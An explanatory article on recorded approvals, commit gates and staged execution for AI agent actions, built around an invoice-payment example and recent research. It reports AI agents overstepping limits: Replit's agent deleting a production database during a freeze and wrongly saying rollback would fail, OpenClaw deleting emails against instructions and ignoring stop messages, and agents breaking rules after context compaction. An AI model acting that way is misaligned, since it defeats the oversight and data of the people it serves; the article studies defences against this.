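# Recorded approvals and staged execution for the actions of AI agents

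## Agent actions, and why a yes in the chat is not enough

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out through tools. Agents answer email, edit customer records, change the code of running systems and pay bills. Some of these steps are hard or impossible to undo, so many agent products stop and ask a person first. *Recorded approval* stores the person's answer in a structured *authorization record*, which other software checks before the action can happen. *Staged execution* prepares the action in full but holds back its effect until that check succeeds. Banks and computer-security engineers worked out the ideas behind both long before language models existed. These ideas matter again because the common substitute, a yes typed into a chat, is much weaker than it looks.

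### Who acts, and who permits

A language model only produces text. To act, it writes a *tool call*, which names a function and gives the values to run it with. The program around the model, called the harness, runs the function and returns the result to the model as text. Many calls only look something up, but others have a *side effect*, which is a change outside the exchange with the model, such as a message sent or money transferred.

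The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. (Older security texts use the word more broadly, for any entity that a system grants access to.) The *approver* is the person entitled to permit a given action, and may be someone other than the person who gave the agent its task.

People often confuse *authentication* and *authorization*, which sound alike. Authentication establishes who is making a request, for example by checking a password. Authorization determines whether that person or program may take the requested action. A bank that has confirmed a customer is Mr Smith must still check whether Mr Smith may empty this particular account.

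Now an example. A firm's payments agent reads incoming invoices, matches them with orders and prepares bank transfers. Today it proposes to pay invoice 7731, for €12,400, to a supplier whose bank details changed yesterday. The change may be innocent, since suppliers do switch banks. It is also a classic sign of invoice fraud, in which somebody writes to the firm in the supplier's name and asks it to use a new account. The firm is the principal, an accounts clerk set the agent its task, and the finance manager is the approver for payments of this size. The tool call would look something like this:

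```
create_payment(invoice="7731", amount="12400.00",
               currency="EUR", account="...4471")
```

The account ending in 4471 is the new one. Until yesterday the firm paid this supplier at an account ending in 0932.

### What the finance manager said yes to

Suppose the firm relies on *conversational consent*, where a person gives permission as ordinary text in the chat with the agent and the model interprets it. The agent writes that invoice 7731 is due and asks whether to pay it. The finance manager types "yes, go ahead".

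She said yes to a sentence that mentioned the invoice and perhaps the amount, but not the account. The model now writes the tool call separately, using the account number from the supplier record, and no part of the software compares the call with the sentence she read. If the new account belongs to a fraudster, she has in some sense approved the fraud without seeing the one detail that would have stopped her. Without that comparison, the software would also miss a mistake by the model, such as getting a digit wrong or paying the neighbouring invoice.

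Crosley (2026), in *AI Agent Approval Prompts Are Not Authorization*, a software practitioner's essay, calls this scope loss, because the user sees the name of a tool but not the file, account or customer it will touch. He adds that the agent usually writes the request for permission itself, so the approver reads a confident case for the action from the system that proposed it. He usefully distinguishes approval, an event in which somebody decides, from authorization, the bounded authority that results from it. The manager's yes was an approval in this sense, but it is much less clear what authority it gave the agent.

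Logging the yes does not help much. *Guarded Commits* (2026), a design for human approvals in language-model workflows, gives the example of a log entry that reads "Alice approved", which does not identify the artifact, execution path or policy version that her approval covered. The entry also has no effect on the payment unless something looks it up and compares it with the pending payment before the money moves.

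### What happens to the yes afterwards

The manager's reply then sits in the model's context, the limited amount of text the model can process at once. When a long session approaches that limit, the harness *compacts* it by having a model summarise the older part and replacing that part with the summary. Compaction prompts are designed to keep the task going, so they emphasise goals, progress and next steps.

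The danger is in losing a "no", a "not yet" or the condition attached to a yes. Losing a plain yes would be harmless, because the agent would presumably ask again. Suppose the manager wrote "yes, once someone has phoned the supplier about the new account". A summary that reads "payment of invoice 7731 approved" looks faithful but omits the phone call. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a very similar failure in agents' long-term memories, which it calls "authority collapse". Memory systems that condense what they store tend to keep a claim and drop the restrictions on its use, so the memory conveys more authority than its source gave. This happened in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model. Storing a label of authority with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions, which lends a little support to keeping approvals as records rather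 than prose.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how compaction affects whether models follow rules. Each test session began with a rule, such as a $100 limit on purchases, continued with routine work until the harness compacted the history, and ended with a request that the rule forbade. Chen ran nine tasks three times each on seven models. No model broke the rule when it was fully visible. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs. The violation rate rose by 43 percentage points for the spending limit and by 62 for a ban on emailing outsiders.

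Violation rates ranged from 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 to zero for GLM-5.1, but GLM's low rate was mostly due to its summaries. When Chen gave GLM a summary written by DeepSeek, it broke the rules in 53% of runs. When he removed the rule from a GLM summary, violations rose to 60%, and when he put it back they returned to zero, which is strong evidence that the missing rule caused the violations.

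The placement of the rule also made a large difference. In a smaller test on three models, a rule in the system message, which the harness preserves, lost nothing through compaction. The same rule given as a user's instruction led to 50 points more violations. A yes or a "wait" in the chat is also a user's instruction, the kind that did worse in this test.

These figures come from deliberately short summaries. When Chen raised the limit from 15 words to 300, the share of summaries that kept the rule rose from 23% to 88%. Most production systems presumably fall somewhere in between. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports the same tendency in real sessions between programmers and coding agents, where compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than specifications of what to build.

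### Who decides whether permission exists

Even if the yes is preserved word for word, the model still has to interpret it. "Fine" might answer the question about invoice 7731 or an unrelated question, and a yes to the invoice may or may not cover the credit note that arrived with it. In a chat, the same model asks for approval, interprets the reply, and acts on its own interpretation.

This matters more because the agent often has the means to act alone. *Guarded Commits* contrasts the agent with the older way of merging code on GitHub, a site where programmers keep and review shared code. The person who approved a merge, the step that adds a change to the shared version, typically also held the session token that authorized it, so approval and execution were tied to one person's credential. With an agent, the agent's process may hold the credential while the person reviews the change somewhere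 else, and the merge can go ahead without the person's approval. In the payments example, the agent would hold the firm's credential for the bank, so the manager's yes would be a signal to the model but would not control whether the payment is made.

The bank cannot tell whether the finance manager permitted this payment either. The payment order carries the firm's key, which lets the bank authenticate the firm's software. But her yes is in a transcript on someone else's server, and a copy of that transcript would be text that anybody could have typed. The firm's auditor has the same problem six months later. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) audited ten agent runtimes, the software frameworks on which agents run. They concluded from reading the programming interfaces that none of the ten produces an approval record that a third party can verify.

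The tools to do this have existed for decades. A *digest* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data, and changing a single digit in the amount or the account changes the digest. Anyone who has the data can recompute the digest and check whether it matches. A *digital signature* is a value that a person's device computes from data, usually from the data's digest, using a secret key that only that device holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature was made from exactly that data with that secret key, but cannot produce such a signature themselves. Pollishetty and Cargill's reference design combines the two. A gateway that the agent cannot reach displays the exact call, the approver's phone signs the digest of that call, and the gateway executes only the call it has stored.

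### Two cases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live production database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that the deletion happened during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any change to production systems. Lemkin had also told the agent to show all proposed changes before implementing them, according to SFist (2025).

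Most of the detail comes from Lemkin's own posts and screenshots, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and wrote that this "should never be possible". The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he then recovered the data by hand. (The OECD's incident monitor, in *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), describes the loss as permanent, but its summary is AI-generated and Fortune's account is the better source.) Much of the press coverage focused on the agent's statement that it had "panicked", which is poor evidence of what went wrong because the model generated it in response to a user demanding an explanation.

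Nobody has reported that the instruction fell out of the agent's context in this case. As far as one can tell, the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent had working access to the production database throughout. Masad's remedies fit that reading. Replit introduced automatic separation between development and production databases, improved its rollback systems and started work on a planning-only mode. The separation and the planning-only mode remove the agent's means of doing damage, whether or not it follows instructions.

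In February 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, began clearing the email inbox of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. Yue sent it several differently worded messages to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer and killed the processes. By its own count, the agent had trashed or archived hundreds of emails. Most mail services let users restore trashed mail for a while, so the word "deleted" in most headlines may overstate the loss.

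Yue attributed the failure to compaction. She said the same workflow had behaved for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost her instruction. The agent's own account seems to contradict her. When she asked afterwards whether it remembered the instruction, it replied "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. But her question had restated the instruction, so a model with no trace of the original could have given the same answer. The loss of an earlier instruction also does not explain why the agent kept deleting emails after she sent new messages telling it to stop. Commenters told Yue that OpenClaw has a plain "stop" command built into its code. If they were right, the software would have carried out that one word directly, whereas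 her sentences went to the model for interpretation.

Compaction can at least produce the first half of the story. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation by giving an agent running on gpt-oss-120b an inbox and Yue's constraint. They compacted the session once it passed 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The next user message said "continue" or something similar and authorized nothing. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted no email before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted email without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the constraint.

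The researchers then repeated the constraint in the first message after compaction. Even with the instruction in view, the agent deleted email in 13 sessions out of 100. gpt-oss-120b is well behind the best current models, which would probably do better, and Chen's seven models never broke a rule they could see in an uncompacted session. Still, keeping instructions in view solves only part of the problem. Wang and colleagues tested a separate program that extracts the user's constraints and appends them to every summary. It kept over 90% of constraints, compared with an average of 17% for ordinary compactors, and compliance rose to between 93% and 96%. That is a useful improvement for an inbox assistant, but a failure rate of 4% to 7% is worrying for an agent that pays invoices of €12,400.

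Yue's agent came up with its own remedy. It wrote a "hard rule" into MEMORY.md, its long-term memory file, to show the plan and get explicit approval before executing. Tom's Hardware notes that such a file effectively survives compaction. But the rule, like the original instruction, is still a sentence that the model has to read and apply to itself.

### Where a yes in the chat will do

Conversational consent is still useful, because it takes no work to build and everybody understands it. The experiments also suggest that it holds up in short sessions with the instruction still in view. Wang and colleagues found that even compaction did limited harm to short contexts. At 10,000 tokens, about 90% of constraints survived in one of their datasets. Yue's weeks of good results on her test inbox fit this, although they also gave her the confidence to try the real one.

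Stricter approval procedures also have drawbacks. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face too many prompts click approve by reflex, and proposes sorting actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they would do if wrong. Crosley would let low-risk reads run without a prompt and log them, and thinks a product that asks for 40 approvals in one run has probably failed before the user clicks. If a firm required a signed record every time its agent renamed a draft, its approvers would soon sign without checking. For a draft, a calendar entry that only its owner sees, or a label on an email, "yes, do that" is enough, because the user can undo the action if the agent misunderstood. Paying invoice 7731 requires more than that, because the firm may never recover the money once it reaches a fraudster's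 account.

### Older answers to the same problem

Banks have long followed the *maker-checker* rule, also called the four-eyes principle, under which one employee enters a payment and another confirms it. The rule is a case of *separation of duties*. Accountants apply this principle more widely, so that the person who authorizes a transaction does not also have custody of the money, keep the books or reconcile them. Two signatures on a cheque are an everyday example. The payments agent with a chat window fails this standard because it prepares the payment, decides whether it has permission, holds the key to the account and writes the log.

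Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder brought the idea into computer security in 1975, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Their principle of *separation of privilege* holds that a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs only one. If different people hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. They credit the observation to Roger Needham and cite as examples bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the correct command. A companion principle, *complete mediation*, requires the system to check authority on every access to every object.

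Two smaller remarks in the paper apply closely to agents. The glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, meant to create an occasion for human judgment about whether the access is needed. According to a footnote, a mechanism that a user can deliberately bypass may be very useful for preventing accidents but has little value as protection. An instruction to "ask me first", typed into a chat, is a mechanism of this kind.

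In a 1987 paper, David Clark and David Wilson applied the accountants' practice to computer security. They argued that businesses care above all about integrity, meaning that nobody can change the records improperly, whereas military security had concentrated on secrecy. In their model, users never touch important data directly. They work through a small set of certified programs, and the system keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data. Each program logs enough to reconstruct what it did, and whoever certifies a program may not also run it. That October a workshop met in Massachusetts in response to the paper, as NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records. The model already contains most of a modern design for agents, with the agent in place of the user and the bank transfer in place of the data. The agent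 may propose a payment, and a separate program that the agent cannot alter makes it.

### Six conditions for a recorded approval

These traditions and the failures above point to six conditions that a stored approval has to meet before anyone should rely on it.

1. The approver had the authority. The finance manager may permit a payment of €12,400. The clerk who set the task may not, and nor may a stranger who has got into the manager's chat account.
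2. The approver was informed. She saw the amount, the account number and the fact that the number changed yesterday, and she saw them as the system holds them, without the agent's paraphrase in between.
3. The approval is specific. It covers €12,400 for invoice 7731 to the account ending in 4471, once. An approval may also cover a class of actions, such as invoices under €500 to accounts the firm has paid before, provided that software can tell what falls inside the class.
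4. The approval is still current. If the supplier's details change again after the yes, or the yes is three weeks old, the manager has to look again.
5. The approver can withdraw it. If a phone call to the supplier exposes the fraud ten minutes later, she can cancel, and the cancellation works without the agent's cooperation for as long as the money has not left.
6. The approval is enforced. Without a valid approval the payment cannot happen, whatever the model writes. In practice this means that the key to the bank sits with the component that checks the record and out of the agent's reach.

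Lemkin and Yue both had authority over their own data, and neither had lifted the instruction to wait, but the other conditions could not protect them without the sixth. A firm can also meet the sixth condition but fail the second. Its system would then pay a fraudster on a valid signature from a finance manager who never noticed the new account. Software can check an approval's scope, its age and the approver's rights by comparing stored values. It can also keep a copy of what was on her screen, but no such comparison can show whether she took it in.

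## The stages of an authorized action

Software must record how far each action has progressed to tell whether its approval is still current, or to cancel that approval in time. Engineers do this with a *state model*, which lists the states an item can be in and the permitted moves between them.

No standard defines the states of an agent's action, and published designs name and divide them differently. The table combines the states that recur across these designs. The *commit gate* in the table is the component described in the sixth condition. It checks the authorization record and is the only component that holds the key to the bank.

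| State | Who or what causes it | What goes on record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The agent | The exact call, its digest, the task and the principal | The later payment has nothing to match |
| Validated | Checking software outside the agent | Which rules ran, and their results | The approver gets requests that are impossible or forbidden anyway |
| Staged | The commit gate | The frozen call, the facts it relies on, and a copy of what the approver will see (the *evidence snapshot*) | The agent writes the call after the yes, and it may differ |
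| Awaiting decision | The commit gate | Who has to decide, and by when | A restart loses the question, or silence passes for an answer |
| Approved | The approver | Her identity, the time, the call's digest, an expiry time | The gate has nothing to check |
| Rejected | The approver, or a rule | Who or what refused, and why | The agent asks again until somebody says yes |
| Expired | The clock | Which time limit ran out | An old yes releases a payment after circumstances have changed |
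| Committing | The commit gate | The attempt, before the order leaves | After a crash, nobody knows that an order may have gone out |
| Committed | The commit gate, on the bank's confirmation | The bank's reference number | Later steps rely on a payment that never happened |
| Failed | The commit gate, on evidence that nothing happened | The bank's refusal | The books show an unpaid invoice as paid |
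| Outcome unknown | The commit gate, when no evidence arrives | The attempt and every later enquiry | Software guesses, and may pay twice |
| Receipted | The commit gate | A *receipt*, which states the decision and what the gate executed | The auditor has only the agent's account |
| Compensated | A second action, such as a refund, with its own approval | A link between the two actions | The books hide the original mistake |

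The agent causes only the first state. *XFlow* (2026), a system for programming multi-agent workflows, describes a shorter sequence in which a value gains authority at each stage. A proposed value has a known producer, a validated one has passed structural checks, and later steps may rely only on a committed one. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for a control layer between agents and their tools, sensibly treats an action without a valid decision record as denied by default.

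Some actions don't go through the stages in the order shown in the table. A failed check moves an action directly from "proposed" to "rejected". An approval can expire, or the approver can withdraw it, until the gate starts to send the call. Any edit to the call returns the action to the first stage.

### Invoice 7731, twice

UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* teach a four-step version of the same sequence: prepare, bind, authorize, execute. The slides include sample code, and nobody appears to have tested it as a system, but the steps are specific enough to apply to the example payment.

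On Monday the agent proposes to pay €12,400 to the account ending in 4471. Checking software confirms that the request is well formed, that invoice 7731 and the supplier exist, and that the agent may propose such payments. The gate freezes the call and records two facts that must still be true when the payment is made: the invoice is unpaid, and the supplier's account ends in 4471. It also saves the screen the finance manager will see, which shows that the account has changed from one ending in 0932.

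The manager is travelling, so the request waits until Thursday. She then phones the supplier on a number from last year's contract, confirms that it has switched banks, and approves. Her approval contains the digest of the tool call, a number that works only once, and an expiry time. The Texas sample code sets the expiry at 15 minutes after her decision, so it does not limit how long a request can wait for approval. The gate checks the noted facts again, records that it is about to send the order, and sends it. The bank returns a reference number, and the gate writes the receipt.

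Suppose a clerk finds a €400 credit note just after the payment is approved, and reduces the amount to €12,000. The gate computes the digest of the edited call. This does not match the approved digest, so the gate blocks the payment and the action returns to "proposed" as a new version.

This will annoy people, because the firm would pay less, to the same account, and the manager would almost certainly agree. But the gate cannot distinguish a harmless edit from a harmful one unless somebody wrote a rule for it beforehand. UT Austin's instruction is to "stop and prepare a new intent; never silently stretch the old approval". A firm that wants some flexibility can have the manager initially approve "up to €12,400", so that the gate can check the edited amount against that limit.

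Editing the amount sends the action back to "proposed" rather than just to "awaiting decision" because the earlier checks ran on the old amount. A higher amount might exceed what the finance manager can approve alone, and the request would then have to go to someone else. The evidence snapshot is also out of date.

A digest of the call detects only edits to the call. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supplier that is added to a blocklist after a payment to it is approved. The payment is unchanged, but nobody would approve it now. The paper's system, EffectMatch, therefore ties each approval to a version of the surrounding facts as well as to the call's content, and a new version makes the approval unusable.

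### A wait of days

Between Monday and Thursday, the firm's servers may restart for an update, or the agent's process may crash. When a program stops, it loses anything it kept only in working memory. The waiting request and everything needed to resume therefore belong in *durable storage*, such as a database on disk.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how LangGraph, a framework for building agents as graphs of steps, pauses for a person's answer. The program saves its state at the step that needs the answer and stops running. When the answer arrives, perhaps days later, the program loads the saved state and continues from there. *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (2026) points out that if a developer leaves out the component that saves the state, a case that pauses for review can never finish, because there is nothing to resume.

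The saved state should include the call itself. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which the system stores the tool's name, the input values and the risk assessment. After approval, the system executes the call from that stored copy, so the model does not write it again. The agent also receives an identifier for the pending request and can process other invoices while it waits for a manager's approval.

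A restart can lose an open request or, worse, turn it into a refusal. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a request that is open when the harness shuts down. The exiting process answers it with "cancel", and the harness then treats this as the person's refusal. The paper leaves open whether requests should survive a restart. Asking again may well be simpler for a coding assistant on a laptop, but a payment that waits three days for a signature probably needs the request to be kept.

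Designers also disagree about whether an agent should ever stop waiting for a decision. Four of the five harnesses tested for *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* wait without limit. Denying the request after a timeout keeps the task from stalling, but it treats the person's silence as a refusal. One compromise is to wait indefinitely and send a single reminder. Recording a timeout as "expired" rather than "rejected" solves much of this problem, because the payment is still not made and the record shows that nobody decided. The agent can then ask again without overriding anyone.

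### When nobody knows whether it happened

The hardest state to handle is "outcome unknown". It occurs, for example, when the gate sends the order to the bank and the connection drops before the bank answers. According to *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), the service may have done nothing, acted once, acted only after the client stopped waiting, acted partially, or acted more than once.

Looking up the payment does not always help. *RetryBench* (2026) explains that the result can be empty because the request failed, because it is still running, or because it succeeded but is not visible yet. A retry completes the task in the first case and creates a duplicate in the other two.

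This is why the gate records the attempt before it sends anything. In *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026), a crash leaves a recorded attempt with no result, and by default the software does not repeat that call until an operator decides what to do. The operator may declare the attempt abandoned and retry. If *k* calls were in progress at the crash, retrying can duplicate at most *k* effects, and the log records who accepted that risk. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a control layer for companies' agents, identifies five intervals in which a crash leaves the outcome uncertain. It changes an outcome from "unknown" to "committed" only after an observation that matches the attempt, though its crash recovery is still incomplete.

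A better solution requires the bank to support *idempotency keys*, identifiers that let a system recognise a repeated request and perform it only once. The gate can then send the same order again under the same key and find out what happened without paying twice. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) tested arrangements of this kind by injecting ten classes of fault on a single machine. In selected comparisons, the configurations with stable identifiers and support from the receiving system produced no duplicates. But outcomes stayed ambiguous without reconciliation, the step that compares the software's own records with the other system's. The full set of safeguards also cut throughput to about a seventh of an unprotected baseline. That slowdown might matter for an agent that makes thousands of small edits, but a firm that pays fifty invoices a day wouldn't notice it.

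A clear report of success can also mislead. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an agent marks an invoice as paid, and an automatic database rule also creates a notification that nobody approved. EffectMatch delays committing the database changes while it compares them with the approved ones and classifies the result as exact, diverged or indeterminate. On twelve business tasks, it accepted every fault-free run and rejected the mismatch in all 39 combinations of task and fault. This works for a database the firm controls, but once an order has reached the bank, the system can only flag the discrepancy and stop the steps that depend on it.

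### More answers than yes and no

The table gives validation only two ways to end, but often the software does not know enough to choose. The most developed treatment of this is Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a specification for systems that intercept agents' actions before they happen. It requires five possible decisions:

- *Allow* lets the action proceed unchanged.
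- *Deny* blocks it.
- *Modify* lets it proceed with different values.
- *Step up* pauses it until a person approves.
- *Defer* suspends it because the available information is missing, ambiguous or contradictory.

A step-up and a deferral both stop the action, but for different reasons. A large payment may be clear and still need the manager's signature, which calls for a step-up. Errico's example of a deferral is an agent that starts replacing passwords outside the usual maintenance window when nothing in the session explains why. More information might settle that case without involving anyone. A system must defer when a rule needs a fact that the session does not yet contain, when two rules of equal priority conflict, or when a confidence score, if there is one, falls below a set threshold. Actions that depend on a deferred one must also wait, while independent ones should proceed. Deferrals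 that time out become denials by default, and if too many deferrals accumulate in one session, the system must refuse further actions.

*Modify* is hard to combine with recorded approval, because if a rule lowers the amount after the manager has signed, the payment is no longer the one she saw. Modification must therefore either happen before staging or send the action back to "proposed" in the table.

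Other designs include something close to deferral. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) separates "held" actions, which lack facts and may continue once those facts arrive, from "rejected" actions, which reliable facts confirm to be violations. It requires the software to store this distinction so that unrelated new evidence cannot turn a rejection into a pass. In *Faramesh*, when a person approves a deferred action, the software evaluates the action again under the current rules, with the approval as one input, so an approval given on Monday cannot override a ban that took effect on Wednesday.

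In *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) divide the uncertain cases differently. Their checker returns "allow", "deny", "indeterminate" or "reauthorize". "Indeterminate" means that the checker cannot reach a verdict, because an observation is missing or the problem is too large. "Reauthorize" means that a relevant rule or fact has changed since the last check, so the earlier permission is no longer valid. The blocklisted supplier would require reauthorization, because the supplier's status changed after the payment was approved. The clerk's edit changed the payment itself, so it requires a new proposal.

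AARM is only a specification. Errico aims to define what such a system must do and reports no experiments. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* working group now develops it, and in August 2026 the software vendor Airia (2026) announced that its product conforms. The announcement indicates that a conformance scheme exists, but a vendor's press release is poor evidence of how well the product blocks actions.

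### Whether the approval could have stopped anything

A payment recorded as "approved" may have been held until it was approved, or the approval may have been logged after the money was sent. Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, records this difference by giving each action a label for how enforceable its approval was. The label shows whether the governance system could pause the action beforehand, whether another system enforced the decision, whether the action ran without a firm gate, or whether the evidence only came in afterwards. An auditor can therefore tell that an approval labeled "observe only" should not count as a control.

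The design has five checkpoints. The software decides whether the action is admissible, opens a record for it, notes the assumptions behind it, waits for approval if policy requires it, and records the outcome. The assumptions step seems worth copying, since the table has no equivalent. If the agent noted "the supplier changed banks, according to an email of 3 March", a reviewer would know which email to look at. Separately, the system the agent runs on can issue records at four stages: before input reaches the model, before a tool runs, after it runs, and before output leaves. Actions that never happened also get a closing record, so a blocked payment still appears in the log.

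Wang tested an implementation on 96 traces from 24 scenarios replayed on four kinds of runtime. It chose the expected route every time, compared with 58% for fixed rules and 38% for a simple risk score. This is weak evidence, because the developer wrote the scenarios and has not published them. A slightly more informative test removed facts about where an action's effects would go, such as whether the destination was public or the account personal, and accuracy fell to 87.5%. Only about half of the expected stage records existed, because some runtimes report actions only after they happen.

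### A call, a plan or a whole task

So far, each approval has covered one payment. UT Austin's slides require approval to cover one exact effect, never a goal. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference architecture, takes nearly the opposite approach, in which the user's whole intent reaches the state "authorized" before the system looks for ways to carry it out. The system then plans and executes under that authority, with a route back to a person if something goes wrong.

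Approving calls one at a time can miss the harm that individually harmless calls cause in combination. Zhu and Wang describe an agent investigating a failed software release. The agent is allowed to select an unreviewed version of the program for examination and to direct customers' traffic to the selected version. The only rule is that unreviewed code must never serve customers. In the safe run, the agent selects the version, records a review and then directs traffic to it. In the unsafe run, it skips the review. The final call is identical in both runs, so a check of that call alone must either block the legitimate release or allow the unreviewed one.

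The payments agent could fail in the same way. Suppose it is allowed to update a supplier's bank details based on a letter, and to pay small invoices to the account on file. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but together they let anyone who can write a letter have those payments sent to their own account.

One remedy still checks each call but also takes the agent's earlier actions into account. Under AARM, after an agent reads customer records, the system can refuse its next email to an outside address, even though it would normally allow each action on its own. Other designs connect each call to the task behind it. *ToolFence* (2026) uses an isolated model to turn the user's request into rules before any untrusted text arrives. A payment must then match the exact recipient and amount in those rules, and it can be made only once. *TraceGrant* (2026) ties each effect to an outstanding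 obligation of the task, evidence for its values, and the remaining budget.

Zhu and Wang go further and require authorization for every change of plan. The principal approves a structured contract for the whole task, which lists the permitted sequences of effects, the resources and the forbidden outcomes. When the agent adds or replaces a subgoal, a checker tests whether the new plan still fits the contract, and each effect gets another check just before it happens.

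The test used 48 pairs of cases, each with a legitimate version and one that strays from the task. The full system completed all 48 legitimate cases and stopped all 48 straying ones. A plain list of permitted calls let 33 of the 48 straying cases reach a forbidden state. A simpler check that used the history and the proposed next steps prevented every forbidden state but let 11 straying cases finish, most of which used wider resources or outdated permissions. That simpler check might be enough for many firms. The cases are hand-built and no language model produced the plans, so the results show that the rules work as designed but don't measure how often real agents stray.

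Checking whole plans also takes a lot of computation. If subgoals can run in parallel, the checker has to consider every order in which their steps might interleave. Two subgoals of four steps each give 70 orders, while three give 12!/(4!·4!·4!) = 34,650, far more than the 256 that the implementation accepts for a combined goal. When a plan exceeds its limits, the implementation returns "indeterminate" and blocks the plan. Somebody also has to write the contract in a formal vocabulary, and the principal has to approve it. A finance manager who can judge one payment in a minute may not be able to judge a list of permitted sequences at all.

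For a payment like invoice 7731, it therefore still seems right to show the approver the exact call, because the amount and the account are what can go wrong. The software can keep the task's history and running totals in the background, and use them to refuse combinations of calls or to send an otherwise routine call to the approver.

Some violations cannot be detected even from a complete history of the task. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) considers a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why she is busy. Suppose it offers different times in two weeks with identical free slots, because a busy slot in one week is a confidential job interview. Each message looks acceptable on its own, and only comparing them shows that the secret affected the offer. The paper proves that a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false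 alarm can detect none of these violations. Any single run could have come from a compliant assistant, so flagging it would risk a false alarm.

Other combinations are easier to catch. In a live test, Pandey and colleagues found that an agent on an openly available model exceeded the user's consent through a series of individually permitted steps in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that checked only whether each step suited the task made no measurable difference, while one that tracked the steps in combination eliminated the failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every class of failure they tried, but there was no monitor to stop it if it had not. For leaks like the scheduling assistant's, a firm has to compare runs or accept false alarms.

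## Choosing which actions need a person's approval

If the finance manager had to approve every action the payments agent took, she would have little time for anything else. The firm therefore has to decide beforehand which actions need her approval, and the checking software outside the agent has to apply that decision to every call.

### What makes an action worth stopping

How much approval an action needs depends mostly on whether someone can undo it. A yes in the chat is enough for a draft, but not for paying an invoice. People can only undo a mistake if they notice it in time, so an edit that nobody looks at for a year is less reversible than it seems. Actions visible outside the firm are also hard to take back, because a supplier who has read an email will remember it.

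A mistake can do more damage when it involves more money or more records. Correcting one supplier's postcode is trivial, but the same edit applied by accident to 2,000 suppliers could take a week to repair. Some actions, such as accepting a supplier's new payment terms, bind the firm legally without moving any money. The first payment to an account also deserves more suspicion than the fortieth, and invoice 7731 would be the first payment to the account ending in 4471.

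Letting the most worrying property decide is safer than giving each property points and adding them up, because a low score for a small amount could cancel out a high score for a brand-new account. The permission system that Yan (2026) built in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* works this way, applying the strictest rule when several match an action.

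Software practitioners already sort requests along similar lines. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 practitioners. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, and 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files. But 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, so read-only access is not always harmless. A firm may regret letting a payments agent open the payroll file even if the agent changes nothing.

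The facts used to decide which actions need approval must come from the firm's own records, not from the agent. For example, the gate can look up whether the firm has paid an account before. Pollishetty and Cargill similarly concluded that an agent's own claim about where a call came from is not a reliable reason to skip approval.

### Four classes for the payments agent

| Class | What the software does | The payments agent's actions |
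|---|---|---|
| Silent | Runs the action and logs it | Reading invoices and orders, matching them, drafting payments and emails |
| Notified | Runs the action and adds it to a list that a clerk reads the same day | Labelling an invoice, correcting a cost code, attaching a document |
| Approved | Holds the action until the approver decides | Paying an invoice, accepting new terms, editing more than 20 records at once |
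| Forbidden | Refuses the action without asking anyone | Changing a supplier's bank details, raising its own limits, deleting log entries |

A forbidden action produces no prompt, so a tired approver cannot let it through by clicking.

Changing a supplier's bank details belongs in the last row because every later payment to that supplier will go to the account on record. This is true even though the change touches one record, moves no money, and a clerk can change it back. The agent can still draft the change for an employee, who phones the supplier and enters it. *Approve the action, not the AI agent* (2026), a guide for operations staff, would let the agent make the change through a restricted workflow, after an independent check with the supplier and approval by two people. Either arrangement is better than treating the change as a small edit.

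The approver's workload depends on which classes of action need approval. Suppose an agent takes 400 actions a day: 340 reads and drafts, 52 small reversible writes and 8 payments. Suppose also that a proper review takes three minutes per action. Reviewing all 60 writes, including the payments, would take 180 minutes a day, while reviewing only the payments would take 24 minutes.

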